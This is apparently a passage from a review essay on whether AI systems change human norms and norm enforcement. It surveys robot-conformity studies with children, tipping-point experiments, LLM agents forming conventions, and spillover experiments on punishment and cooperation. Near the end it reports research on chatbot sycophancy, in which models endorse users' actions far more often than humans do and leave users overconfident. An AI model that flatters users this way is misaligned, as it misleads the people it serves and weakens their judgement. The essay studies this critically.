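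Adults can also tell children whom to punish. ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020) describes an experiment in which House, Silk and colleagues tried this with children aged 4 to 14 in six societies. The children could give up a reward to take one away from a player who had either shared equally or taken more. Beforehand, each child watched one of three videos. In one, an adult recommended punishing players who took more and disapproved of punishing those who shared equally. In another, the adult gave the opposite advice, and in the third, the adult said that punishing either kind was fine.

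In four of the societies, children punished selfish choices more than generous ones by about age nine or ten. Advice to punish selfishness also had a stronger effect there than advice to punish generosity. The researchers suggest that the children were already sure punishing generosity was wrong but less certain what to do about selfishness. Instructions can therefore redirect enforcement, but more easily where people are undecided. If the same holds for advice from a machine, a chatbot could more easily get people to enforce a rule about citing sources, on which many have no firm view, than one that offends their sense of fairness.

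### Can a machine be the source?

Children sometimes go along with machines. In a 2018 experiment by Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues, participants judged which of three lines matched a fourth, after three small humanoid robots had all given the same wrong answer. According to Bielefeld University's *Children Put on by Robots* (2018), children aged seven to nine gave in to the robots, while adults resisted them. Adults may still be susceptible, since *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) cites later research in which they conformed to a social robot. But agreeing with a robot about the length of a line is different from learning a social norm.

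Schleihauf, Hoehl and colleagues (2020) studied what children did rather than what they said. They had 107 children aged five and six watch either a robot or a person open a puzzle box, first with needless steps, then efficiently, then with the needless steps again. After each demonstration, the children copied the method they had just seen, even though by the third they knew a shorter way. The researchers did not test whether the children would object to someone else using a different method.

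Williams, Breazeal and colleagues (2018), in *My Doll Says It's OK*, asked children aged 4 to 10 whether various kinds of behaviour were OK, then asked them again. Before answering the second time, 12 children heard a talking doll called Cayla, which the researchers controlled by phone, say that all of the behaviour was OK. Another 14 heard an adult say so, and 14 heard neither. Children who heard the doll changed their answers about teasing and hitting from "not OK" to "OK" more often than children who heard neither. Their answers about conventions, such as standing up during story time, did not shift detectably. The adult had the opposite pattern of effects. The groups were so small that the difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers suspect that some children were just testing how the doll would react.

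The doll then urged the children to look inside a box that a researcher had told them to leave alone, but almost none did. One boy moved the box away and told the doll, "No Cayla, you're being very naughty." He was enforcing a person's rule on a machine, whereas indirect influence requires people to enforce norms they picked up from a machine on each other.

*Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest thing to a machine-taught habit passing into human conversation. In the study, 22 children aged 5 to 10 used a tablet to chat with a cartoon agent that a hidden researcher controlled. The agent told them that it sometimes spoke very slowly and that saying "bungo" would remind it to speed up. Later, a second agent, a parent and an unfamiliar researcher each slowed down on purpose, without mentioning the word. Because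 the word was arbitrary, any child who used it had almost certainly learned it from the first agent.

Seventeen of the 22 children (77%) said "bungo" to the second agent. Thirteen of 19 (68%) said it to their parent in the laboratory, and 11 of 20 (55%) did at home. Only 4 of 22 (18%) said it to the researcher. Most children waited politely while she dragged out her questions, though a few smirked or glanced at their parents.

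Most children who said "bungo" to their parents did so as a joke, although the word asks the listener to speak faster and so looks like a correction. One girl said it at home when her mother slowed down, then laughed because her father didn't understand. In the laboratory, a boy imitated the slow speech and his mother answered "bungo". She had watched his session with the agents, so the exchange does not show the word reaching someone with no exposure to them. The children also did not claim that people ought to speed up when they heard the word. Hiniker and colleagues had no comparison group that learned the word from a person, so we cannot tell whether children would have used a human teacher's word more freely with strangers.

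These machines were simple or operated by a person, whereas current language models can hold an open-ended conversation on their own. Some researchers now want to use them to teach children social skills. *Lilo* (2026) presents AI agents that children can practise digital communication with. It cites a review of commercial voice agents for social and emotional learning, which found that most lectured children or ignored what they said. It also draws on the "bungo" study to argue that designers should consider what norms children already hold and how they distinguish people from machines. If such agents hold children's attention better than the older products did, children may pick up more from them than the earlier experiments suggest.

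Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, told preschoolers in China about people and robots who queued properly or cut in line, then asked which of them to save from an oncoming vehicle. When the stories were about conventions such as queuing, children rated their decisions as about equally appropriate for people and robots. When the stories were about morality, they thought it more appropriate to save a badly behaved human than a badly behaved robot. Children may therefore expect robots to follow human conventions, but the experiment did not test whether they would accept a convention from a robot.

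### Copying a machine is different from enforcing its rule

The experiments with machines measured whether children agreed with a machine, copied it or reused its words. A child can do all of these without correcting anyone. A direct test could use the protest method with a chatbot or robot as the teacher. The machine would show a child how to dax, and then a playmate who had never interacted with it would play differently. Researchers would count how often the child objected and whether she appealed to a rule, and compare her with children who had learned the same game from a person. There appears to be no such experiment in the older robot research or in the 2025 and 2026 work on chatbots and AI toys.

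The existing evidence does not settle what such a study would find. Three-year-olds will enforce an action after watching an adult who ignores them, as long as he seems to know what he is doing. Chatbots usually sound confident, so they might have the same effect. Children also enforce rules they have invented alone, so a rule may not need a respected source. But they enforce game rules mainly within their own group, and few of them tried "bungo" on a stranger. Several children in the doll experiment treated Cayla as a younger child still learning how to behave, and they would be unlikely to ask her what to demand of their friends. Even if children did enforce the machine's rule, the playmate might comply only briefly, without adopting the rule or correcting anyone else.

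## How does a minority's practice become everyone's norm?

Changing what a whole group considers normal takes more than one playmate accepting a correction. Researchers have studied how a practice takes over a group by using practices that hardly anyone could feel strongly about, such as which name to give a face in a photograph. Nobody has a reason to prefer one name over another, so researchers can measure how a name's spread depends on who uses it and who meets whom.

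### Agreement without a leader

In the naming game, randomly paired players earn a reward for choosing the same word. Centola and Baronchelli ran it with people recruited online (*The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, 2015). Everyone in a group saw the same picture of a face. In each round, two players typed a name for it at the same time, without conferring. If the names matched, each player earned $0.50. If they didn't, each lost $0.25, although nobody's balance could fall below zero. The players then saw each other's answers and moved on to new partners. They did not know how many people were playing and got no reward for agreement across the whole group.

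When any player could meet any other, one name always took over. In groups of 24, more than 60% of players were using the winning name by round 12, and all of them were by round 22. Groups of 48 and one group of 96 also reached agreement in about the same number of rounds. Players had proposed more names than there were people in the group, so they had not all started from the same obvious choice. Afterwards, everyone who answered a survey could say which name had won, but nobody knew how many people were using it.

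In other groups, each player could meet only the same four people. Neighbours quickly agreed, but different parts of the group settled on different names, and no name spread to the whole group. After 25 rounds, about a third of the players on average used the most popular name. A forum with many separate boards might likewise develop different manners on each.

The names were conventions, not social norms. Players lost money when they failed to match, but nobody told them that their choice was wrong.

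### A committed quarter can overturn a convention

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a minority could replace a name that a group had already agreed on. The researchers placed 194 people in ten groups of 20 to 30 and paid them 10 cents each time they entered the same name as their partner. Once a group agreed on a name, several confederates, known as a committed minority, began entering a different one and stuck to it whatever their partners did. The confederates made up less than 25% of the players in five groups and between 25% and 31% in the other five.

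All five larger minorities succeeded, with 72% to 100% of the other players using the new name by the end. The five smaller minorities failed, with an average of only 6% of the other players using it by the last round. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

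A committed quarter of a group can win over the rest because players don't know what the whole group is doing. Centola and colleagues assume that each player uses the name she has seen most often in her last 12 or so interactions, a rule that correctly predicted about 80% of participants' choices. If a quarter of the group is committed to a new name, a player will see it about three times in 12 on average, but about 1 player in 70 will by chance see it at least seven times and switch. Her partners then see the new name a little more often, which makes them more likely to switch too. If the minority is only 21%, about 1 player in 190 sees the new name that often, and the few converts soon meet enough users of the old name to go back to it.

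Participants could not tell the confederates from the other players. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), a review of this research, describes the confederates as computer bots. If so, simple scripted programs were enough to change the name people gave a face.

The forum's 100 assistant users are 10% of its members, well short of a quarter. However, members encounter each other through posts, so 100 members who write a third of the posts could have more influence than their number implies. They would also have to keep citing sources when nobody else did. Real users may not be that persistent, though an assistant that repeats its hint with every draft would help them continue.

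### Estimates of the tipping point vary widely

Centola and colleagues emphasise that 25% is not a universal figure. *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) reports their simulations of the game under other assumptions, and the table shows how large a minority had to be to change the convention in several of them. In an earlier model, by Xie and colleagues, players picked at random from the names they remembered instead of choosing the most common one. The two models are otherwise the same, so this rule alone accounts for the difference between 10% and 24%.

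| Assumption about the players | Committed minority needed |
|---|---|
| Remember 12 interactions, no preference between names | 24% |
| Remember only 4 interactions | Just over 10% |
| Remember 100 interactions | 40% |
| Like the new name twice as much as the old one | Under 10% |
| Pick at random from remembered names (Xie and colleagues) | 10% |

Estimates of the minority needed differ even more outside the laboratory. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) cites proposed thresholds of 30% to 40% for changing gender conventions in corporate leadership, and other work in which minorities as small as 0.3% set off considerable linguistic and social change. Observers of real societies cannot vary the size of the minority while holding everything else constant, so some very small minorities may have succeeded because many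 others were already inclined to change. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes 20% to 30% as typical for conventions, but notes that the threshold depends on how people are connected and how they think.

An investigator therefore can't rule out AI influence because only 10% of a community uses a system, or infer it because 30% do.

### When does it pay to switch?

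Players in the naming game lose money when they fail to match, but people on a forum may also face rebukes. According to a popular theory, this pressure to conform creates tipping points. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler tested a model of this kind in a large laboratory experiment. As participants' preferences gradually moved away from the existing norm, they had to weigh the benefit of abandoning it against the penalty for differing from others.

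A very simple model shows how such a threshold arises. Suppose a share x of the group follows a new norm and the rest follow the old one. Each side sanctions the other, and someone whom the entire group opposed would suffer a cost of s. The new practice also takes extra effort, c, such as the time needed to find a source. A member then faces these costs:

- following the new norm = c + s × (1 − x)
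- following the old norm = s × x

People who adopt the new norm do better than those who keep the old one only when x is greater than 1/2 + c/(2s). If s is 1 and c is 0.2, the threshold is 0.6. Above the threshold, each person who switches gives the next more reason to switch.

If the new practice takes no extra effort, a player who knew exactly what everyone was doing would gain by switching once half the group had adopted it. In the naming game, however, a committed quarter was enough. A committed group smaller than half can reach that threshold by first winning over people who happen to have met many of its members.

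The threshold also depends on which side imposes sanctions. Forum members may scold someone for leaving out a source, but they are unlikely to scold anyone for including one. If only followers of the new norm impose sanctions, a member loses c by switching and s × x by refusing, so the threshold falls to c/s, or 0.2 with the same numbers. Weak sanctions raise the threshold. If both sides impose sanctions but these are no worse than the effort of finding a source, no share of followers is large enough to make switching worthwhile.

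People act on their estimate of x, which can be wrong. If both sides impose sanctions and members overestimate the share of followers by 0.25, switching will seem worthwhile once the real share passes 0.35, because they will think it has passed 0.6. On the forum, just over 350 members would be citing sources while the rest believed that more than 600 were. Such errors are plausible. Kitts found that residents of five vegetarian housing cooperatives overestimated support for dietary rules that members enforced in public but broke in private.

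As members switch, the real share rises towards 1 and their belief comes true. A survey at the right moment would have found members believing that 600 people followed the rule when only 350 did, which would have suggested that something had distorted their view of the group. A survey a few months later would find no overestimate, because by then almost everyone would follow the rule and members would know that.

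### Why people enforce rules they dislike

The simple model assumes that people enforce the norm they follow. That seems odd if they follow it only to avoid trouble, because they would be better off if the rule disappeared. In *The Emperor's Dilemma*, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) propose that such people enforce the rule to appear sincere. Committed supporters tend to despise those who comply only to fit in, and people can avoid that suspicion by criticising somebody else. The title refers to Hans Christian Andersen's story in which everybody praises an emperor's non-existent clothes for fear of seeming stupid. On the forum, a member who privately thinks the sourcing rule is silly might add links to avoid a scolding, then scold others so that nobody doubts her.

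This motive differs from the fear of higher-order punishment because nobody has to threaten people who stay silent. It also makes a disliked norm harder to dislodge than pluralistic ignorance alone would. If people only imagined that others would enforce the norm, one open dissenter who went unpunished could show them they were wrong, as the child does in Andersen's story. When people really do enforce it, they rebuke the dissenter instead.

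Centola, Willer and Macy simulated this process on a grid of 1,000 agents, each with eight neighbours. Five agents were true believers who always followed the norm and enforced it whenever too many neighbours broke it. The other 995 opposed it, with convictions ranging from almost zero to 0.38. Nobody was enforcing anything at the start. Opponents complied if the share of their neighbours enforcing the norm exceeded the share enforcing its opposite by more than the strength of their conviction. They also began enforcing the norm themselves if this difference exceeded their conviction by more than 0.125, or one neighbour in eight.

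Suppose an opponent lives next to three believers who all enforce the norm. The pressure on him is three-eighths, or 0.375, so he will comply unless his conviction is unusually strong. If his conviction is below 0.25, as it is for about two-thirds of opponents, he will also enforce the norm. This puts more pressure on his other neighbours, and some of them join in. In the simulation, this chain reaction could continue until nearly everyone complied with a norm that more than 99% of them opposed. Adding an equal number of unshakeable opponents did not stop it.

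The five believers spread the norm only when they were close together on the grid. When they were scattered, or when every agent could observe all the others, the norm failed to spread because opponents could see how little support it had. Replacing more than about 1% of the local links with random links between distant parts of the grid made the cascades smaller and rarer, and replacing more than 10% stopped them. Such links are known to speed up the spread of news and disease, but here they gave agents a more accurate picture of the group and reduced the overlap between neighbourhoods that had let pressure build up.

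A disliked rule depends on people misjudging how popular it is, which is easier in small circles. In the naming game, players had no reason to dislike any particular name, so exposure to the whole group helped them agree, and a single name won only if everybody could meet everybody. If the forum's assistant users all gathered on one board, they might establish an unpopular sourcing rule there and let it spread to neighbouring boards, even though they would fail if scattered evenly across the forum.

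The researchers describe their model as highly specific, and its results can depend heavily on the details. When they let agents gradually come to believe in the norm they were enforcing, the norm collapsed. New believers no longer had to prove their sincerity, and they weren't committed enough to enforce the rule out of conviction, though real converts can be much more zealous. Pressure on the remaining opponents fell, and in one typical run two-thirds of the population eventually refused to comply.

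### Wine, vinegar and a nonsensical essay

In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009), Willer, Kuwabara and Macy tested the model's central assumption. In their first experiment, 52 students each tasted three samples of non-alcoholic wine. Samples A and B came from the same bottle, and the researchers had added vinegar to C. Before rating the samples, participants saw the ratings of four other tasters, all simulated by computer. All four praised A and rated B far lower, and three rated B below even the vinegar sample. A fifth simulated taster, who answered after the participant, rated A and B equally.

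Participants then graded each taster's ability. The researchers told half the participants that the whole group would see these grades and the other half that the grades would stay anonymous. They also led everyone to expect a face-to-face discussion afterwards, so that participants would worry about looking foolish.

Of the 51 participants with usable data, 27 rated B below A and so went along with the majority at least partly. These participants graded the majority above the dissenter when their grades were public, but preferred the dissenter when their grades were anonymous. Participants who had not gone along preferred the dissenter in both cases.

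The second experiment replaced the wine with an essay that the physicist Alan Sokal had written as deliberate nonsense. The researchers attributed it to a distinguished Harvard professor and recruited 76 students to evaluate it. Students who rated the essay privately gave it an average of 1.56 on a scale where an A is 4 points. Those who rated it publicly, after four simulated readers had praised it, gave it 2.73. Students who had joined in the praise then graded a dissenting reader lower than the admirers when their grades were public, but about the same when their grades were anonymous.

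Willer and colleagues found in a third study that observers take enforcement as a sign of genuine support. A person who rebukes others to hide her doubts may therefore convince them that the rule is more popular than it is, which gives them a reason to hide their own doubts.

These results make false enforcement credible, with some reservations. The samples were small, participants graded strangers, and the researchers designed the situation to make participants anxious. The researchers randomly chose whose grades would be public, but participants decided whether to conform, so those who did may have been more eager to please in general. Each participant faced only simulated companions, so the experiments could not show whether one person's false enforcement leads another person to do the same.

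There also seems to be a limit to what people will endorse. In a pilot, the simulated tasters praised the vinegar sample, but the 18 real participants refused to agree. Willer and colleagues suggest that false enforcement may require some uncertainty unless the pressure is severe. People can doubt their own judgement about whether an ordinary forum post needs a source.

### A norm can outlast whoever started it

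In the 2005 simulation, the believers stopped enforcing the norm once everyone around them complied, and the opponents kept it going by policing each other. Centola and colleagues compare the believers to the swindlers in Andersen's story, who can quietly leave the village because the citizens now do the enforcing.

The threshold model gives the same result without any false enforcement. Suppose all 1,000 forum members have come to cite their sources, and the company then withdraws the writing assistant. Even if the assistant's 100 users immediately stop citing, the share of members who cite falls only to 0.9. A member is better off not citing only when that share is below 0.6, so another 300 members would have to stop first, and the majority would disapprove of each of them. Withdrawing the assistant to see whether the norm fades would therefore be a poor test of whether the assistant had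 caused it.

Such a norm can still break down. If hardly anyone breaks the rule, members may get out of the habit of enforcing it. If the penalty for not citing drops to 0.2, the same as the effort of finding a source, citing is no longer worth the effort as soon as anyone lapses, and the norm can collapse. Members might also discover that most of them dislike the rule and agree to drop it.

Support for the claim that a new norm persists comes mainly from models. The confederates in the 2018 experiment kept using their name until the game ended, so the experiment did not test whether the new convention would have survived without them. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler explain in VoxEU's *social tipping points and forecasting norm change* that outside the laboratory it is difficult to know whether a norm reflects people's current attitudes or lags behind them. A norm may last because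 people have come to agree with it or because they are afraid to be the first to abandon it.

### Language models form conventions too

Ashery and colleagues (*Science Advances*, 2025) had AI agents play the naming game in populations of 24 copies of one language model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Llama. The agents chose from ten letters of the alphabet, gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch, and could see their last five interactions. The researchers did not tell them that they belonged to a larger group. Every population settled on a single letter, by round 15 for three of the four models. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

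When agents could choose only Q or M, they showed no clear preference on their first turn, yet separate populations of the same model usually settled on the same letter. The populations' preference emerged from how agents responded to particular histories of successes and failures, so a researcher who tested one agent on its own would have missed it.

Committed agents could also overturn an established letter, but the number required varied widely. In one model, 2% of the population was enough to replace the less favoured letter, while in another it took 67% to replace the favoured one. Populations of a third model abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) confirms more generally that the threshold in such populations depends on which two conventions are competing.

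The committed agents' position in a network also matters. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026), simulated agents followed decision rules extracted from four language models. In the network where connections were most unequally distributed among agents, the typical threshold was 3% if the committed agents had the most connections, 16% if their positions were random, and 35% if they had the fewest connections.

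Like human groups, populations of language models can agree on a norm without a leader and can switch to a new one when a large enough minority uses it. But the minority size needed for models is a poor guide to the size needed for people. Copies of one model share the same quirks, which push the whole population in one direction, whereas people's preferences are more likely to differ and partly cancel out. The AI agents also switched more readily. When Ashery and colleagues examined one Llama model closely, an agent whose first attempt failed switched to its partner's letter about 97% of the time, while participants in the 2018 experiment behaved as if they were weighing around 12 past interactions.

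Differences in procedure can also make people and machines look more different than they are. Human groups never agreed on a name when each player had only four neighbours, while most of Passaro and colleagues' simulated populations did, even on equally sparse networks. But the people played for about 30 rounds and the simulated agents for up to 100,000, so the human groups might have agreed given more rounds.

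Above all, the agents had no reputation to protect and no colleagues to offend. They scored points for matching letters, and none rebuked another or pretended to like a letter to seem sincere. Ashery and colleagues say they do not treat the models as stand-ins for human participants, and they call for experiments on groups that mix people with AI agents.

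## Does dealing with AI change how people judge and punish each other?

Several research teams have tested whether contact with a machine changes how people treat the next human they meet. If it does, AI could affect norms without introducing new rules, by making people more or less willing to enforce the rules they already have.

### Less punishment after an unfair AI

*AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments closest to norm enforcement, with 2,425 participants. Each participant first received an unfair share that they could not refuse. The researchers randomly attributed the decision to an AI or a human. In a second game, participants divided money themselves and could give up some of their own to punish a human player who had acted selfishly but had no part in the first game. Unlike in the standard third-party punishment game, participants had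 just been treated unfairly themselves.

| Experiment | Participants | Punished after an unfair AI | Punished after an unfair human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 12% | 19% |
| 2a (a year before ChatGPT's release) | 401 | 78% | 88% |
| 2b (a year after ChatGPT's release) | 521 | 74% | 84% |
| 3 | 1,004 | 64% | 77% |

Punishment was much more common from experiment 2a onwards, probably because the researchers added a player who had behaved fairly. Participants could then reward the fair player and punish the selfish one with the same choice. In all four experiments, the odds of punishing were about half as high after dealing with an unfair AI as after dealing with an unfair human. The gap was almost the same before and after ChatGPT's release, which suggests it does not depend on how familiar people are with AI. In experiment 3, the first game divided time and the second divided real money,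 so the effect carried over from one kind of unfairness to another.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in blame. Participants held an AI less responsible than a human for the same unfair decision. According to the researchers, this weakened participants' desire to see injustice punished, so they let the selfish player off more often.

Longoni (2025), one of the researchers, writes in *After interacting with AI, our behavior toward people changes* that people who feel an AI has treated them unfairly tend to behave less prosocially towards others. The experiments support a slightly weaker claim, because they compared an unfair AI with an unfair human and had no group that received a fair share. If 64% of people would have punished the selfish player in experiment 3 without being treated unfairly first, then the unfair AI had no effect and the unfair human made participants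 more willing to punish.

The distinction matters less where AI takes over decisions that people used to make. Suppose the forum replaces its human moderators with an automated one that sometimes deletes posts unfairly. Under either explanation, members whose posts are unfairly deleted might be less inclined to rebuke others than if a human had deleted them. An investigator could easily overlook this because there is no record of the rebukes members chose not to write.

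### More punishment while teaching an AI

Other experiments have found that AI can make people punish more. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so rejecting an unfair offer punishes the proposer at the second player's own expense.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two experiments. In the first, 213 people each accepted or rejected 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers came from an AI and half from other participants. About half the people learned that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session, and a picture of a webcam reminded them of this in every round. This group rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the control group did, but the two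 groups accepted offers of $4 or more about equally often.

People training the AI may have wanted better offers for themselves later. To test this, the second experiment included participants who were told that only other people would face the AI they trained. They rejected unfair offers about as often as participants who expected to face it themselves, and both groups rejected more than the control group did. But turning down $3 cost participants at most 15 cents, because they were paid only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round.

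Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found the same tendency across five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. People who had trained an AI kept responding the same way when they played again, even after learning that their responses would no longer train anything. The researchers conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool cautions that the motive is unclear and that the task may just have brought out people's natural tendency to reject offers that seem unfair.

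A follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), gives some support to that idea. In its three experiments, some participants trained an AI that would later respond to proposals from them or from others. Accepting low offers would have earned them more right away and could have taught the AI to accept low offers too, but they still rejected unfair offers. This looks more like an intuitive reaction than a calculation.

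The 2023 experiments suggest that people changed their behaviour because they believed an AI would learn from their choices. The control group also received offers from an AI but did not have this belief. Treiman gives a broader explanation in Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals*, saying that introducing the idea of AI was enough to change people's behaviour.

These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues because the participants were in different positions and the researchers measured different behavior. People in Zhang's experiments received an unfair share and could do nothing about it, and the researchers then recorded how they treated a selfish stranger in a new game. People in Treiman's experiments could refuse an unfair share, and some had reason to think that refusing would teach the AI to be fair. Treiman and colleagues recorded how they responded to offers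 in the same game as before. Someone could insist on fairness while teaching an AI and still tolerate a stranger's selfishness after an AI had treated her unfairly.

The evidence on blame is harder to reconcile. If people hold machines less responsible, they might tolerate more unfairness from them, and most earlier ultimatum experiments found this greater tolerance. In the 2023 experiments, however, participants accepted unfair offers from the AI and from humans at similar rates. Treiman and colleagues suggest that their online participants, who saw only an anonymous silhouette, may not have felt much towards the human proposers either.

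These findings suggest that the same writing assistant could have opposite effects on the forum depending on how members use it. Members who rate its suggestions to train it may start to see themselves as setting a standard and become stricter about sources, but the experiments tested this only with money.

### Harsher ratings and less cooperation

Contact with AI can also affect people when the AI has done nothing unfair. In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) asked 1,261 people recruited online to write a funny caption for a photo with the help of a partner. Some believed the partner was an AI and others believed it was a person called Alex, but everyone was chatting with GPT-4. After two and a half minutes, they rated a caption supposedly written by another participant, Taylor, from 1 to 10.

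Participants who thought they had worked with an AI rated Taylor's caption lower, by 0.24 standard deviations in the first study. In the second, the gap was 0.24 for a rating that Taylor would supposedly see and 0.21 for one that only the researchers would see. With a gap of 0.24, a random person from the AI group would give a lower rating than a random person from the other group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the partner's label made no difference.

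Taylor's caption was identical for everyone. A separate sample of 946 people found the captions from the two groups equally funny, so participants who worked with a supposed AI had not got used to better jokes. They were also no more likely to suspect that Taylor was a bot. This makes it fairly clear that people's beliefs about their partner caused the difference. But the study had no group that worked alone, so working with "Alex" may have made people more generous, rather than the supposed AI making them harsher. Participants rated the caption straight after the chat, so Tey and colleagues do not know how long the effect lasts.

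Harsher ratings could lead to more enforcement, whereas people in Zhang's experiments enforced norms less after dealing with an unfair AI. But giving a joke a low score is different from punishing someone for breaking a norm. A forum member who has become more critical might complain about dull posts but care no more than before about missing sources.

*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments on cooperation with 4,171 people. Participants played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a programmed partner, which the researchers described as either a bot or another participant. Some partners always cooperated, some always defected and some chose at random. Others played tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the participant's previous move. Participants then played ten more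 rounds with a new partner, who was a real person in nearly all cases.

People who believed they had played with a bot cooperated less with the new partner, whichever strategy the bot had followed. In the first experiment, their odds of cooperating were about half those of people who believed they had played with a human. This may be partly because they were also more likely to suspect that the new partner wasn't real. In the second experiment, the researchers matched people without regard to their earlier experience, and the difference in suspicion disappeared. The odds of cooperating were still about a quarter lower for people who believed they had played with a bot.

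The first partner's behaviour also affected how people played the new game. In the second experiment, people whose partner had played tit for tat began with almost twice the odds of cooperating as those whose partner had chosen at random, but this advantage faded by about the fifth round. People whose partner had always defected began at the same level as the random group but were cooperating less by round four. The partner's behaviour had about the same effect whether people thought it was a bot or a human. A cooperative bot can therefore encourage people to cooperate with each other, at least briefly, which partly offsets the effect of its being a bot.

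Harrell and Traeger think lower empathy explains some of the drop in cooperation. People who expected to play with a bot reported less empathy for their partner, and adjusting for this reduced the later gap in the odds of cooperating from about 26% to 18%. The bots were simple programs shown on screen as a picture of a robot, and the researchers note that a conversational AI might have different effects.

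### Does following an AI's advice work as an excuse?

AI can also affect enforcement by advising the person who breaks a norm. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let evaluators punish real people who had made selfish or prosocial decisions, with money at stake. Before deciding, some of these people had received advice from an AI or a human, and others had received none. The advice encouraged either selfish or prosocial behaviour.

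Evaluators punished selfish people more leniently if the advice had encouraged selfishness, and more harshly if those people had ignored advice to be prosocial. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human did not affect the punishment, but evaluators considered selfish people more responsible if they had followed an AI than if they had followed a human. This fits with the idea that people blame machines less, which may leave more of the responsibility with the person who follows one.

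Suppose a version of the writing assistant told users that sources were unnecessary. If other members knew about this advice, a member who followed it could expect a milder rebuke than one who left out a source on her own. On most forums they wouldn't know, because a post does not show what an assistant recommended. If they did, the assistant could weaken enforcement even among members who never use it.

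### Driving assistance and turn-taking

Shirado and colleagues (2023) found that steering assistance had a lasting effect on turn-taking in a driving experiment based on a repeated game of chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each prefers that the other swerve. If neither swerves, they crash, but they can share the burden fairly by taking turns to give way.

Christakis (2023), one of the researchers, adds in *We need to focus more on the social effects of AI* that crashes became more frequent when people went back to driving without assistance. He mentions automatic braking as well as automatic steering, while Yasseri and colleagues attribute the loss of turn-taking to steering assistance alone.

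Less practice in returning favours could explain this result, without any blame or irritation towards machines. A driver can return the favour in the next round if the other driver swerves, but has no favour to return if the vehicle swerves by itself. Yasseri and colleagues similarly argue that automating part of an interaction can remove opportunities for people to establish reciprocity. The same could happen on a forum whose assistant automatically inserted missing sources. Members would no longer ask each other for sources or thank each other for finding them, and they might be slow to start again if the assistant disappeared.

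### The norm leakage hypothesis

Gu and colleagues bring several of these findings together in their norm leakage hypothesis, which reverses an older idea in research on computers, that people bring human manners to machines. A chatbot responds to a blunt command as readily as to a polite request, so users have little reason to be polite and may start speaking bluntly to people too. Christakis worries that young children in homes with a voice assistant could learn that "Alexa: weather!" is a normal way to address others.

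Gu and colleagues suspect that sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users, makes this worse. They cite research in which 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human respondents did. In related experiments, a single conversation with a sycophantic model left people more confident in their own judgement and less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. That confidence may make people quicker to correct others and slower to accept correction, but the experiments did not measure norm enforcement.

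The researchers say it is unclear how large the effect is in everyday life or how long it lasts. They discuss a four-week study in which people who used a chatbot more reported socialising less, but the study had no group without AI, and lonely people may simply have used the chatbot more. Heavy users might be more susceptible than others, but hardly anyone has tested this. Messaging apps already encourage people to be brief and direct, which would make an effect of AI hard to isolate. Some people may even practise patience with a chatbot and become more considerate.

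The study by Tey and colleagues supports the hypothesis less directly than it may seem to. Participants were more demanding and less warm towards a partner they believed was an AI, but not significantly less polite. The researchers observed the demanding language only in the conversation with that partner. The effect that carried over to Taylor was a lower rating, which could have come from a worse mood, a higher standard or a habit of giving orders. A 2025 article, *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, also describes it as unclear whether people's behaviour towards AI assistants affects how they treat others in real life.

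### From a changed person to a changed norm

Both Tey and colleagues and Harrell and Traeger call their results spillovers, meaning that an effect carries over from one setting to another in the same person. The word can also mean an effect that passes from an exposed person to an unexposed one, but their experiments were not designed to measure that. The researchers recorded whether people who had dealt with a real or supposed AI later punished less, gave lower ratings or cooperated less.

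Such carry-over is not a new norm without the shared expectations and reinforcement that Yasseri and colleagues require. A participant who does not punish a selfish player after an unfair AI decision may still believe that most people would punish that player and would be right to. On Bicchieri's definition, the norm of fairness is still intact even though one person failed to enforce it. The norm would begin to change only if others noticed that selfishness went unpunished and revised their beliefs about what people do or approve of.

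Expectations about the group also affect how much trust people gain by upholding a norm. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* reports five studies based on the third-party punishment game, some with bots among the players. People who shared or punished as the norm required were trusted more than those who did not, and this advantage was larger when people thought the norm was more widely accepted. In groups with bots, making the consensus clearer could increase the advantage. A forum member who has picked up a rule from an AI assistant may therefore gain little trust by enforcing it while other members doubt that anyone else accepts it.

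A rough calculation suggests that an established norm could withstand effects of the size found so far. In the threshold model with one-sided sanctions, citing sources was worth the effort once more than 20% of forum members did it. If everyone punished 17% less often, the relative difference in Zhang and colleagues' last experiment, the threshold would rise to about 24%. If only the assistant's 100 users punished less, it would rise only slightly above 20%. Either change would be harmless where nearly everybody cites sources, but could matter where only a fifth of members do.

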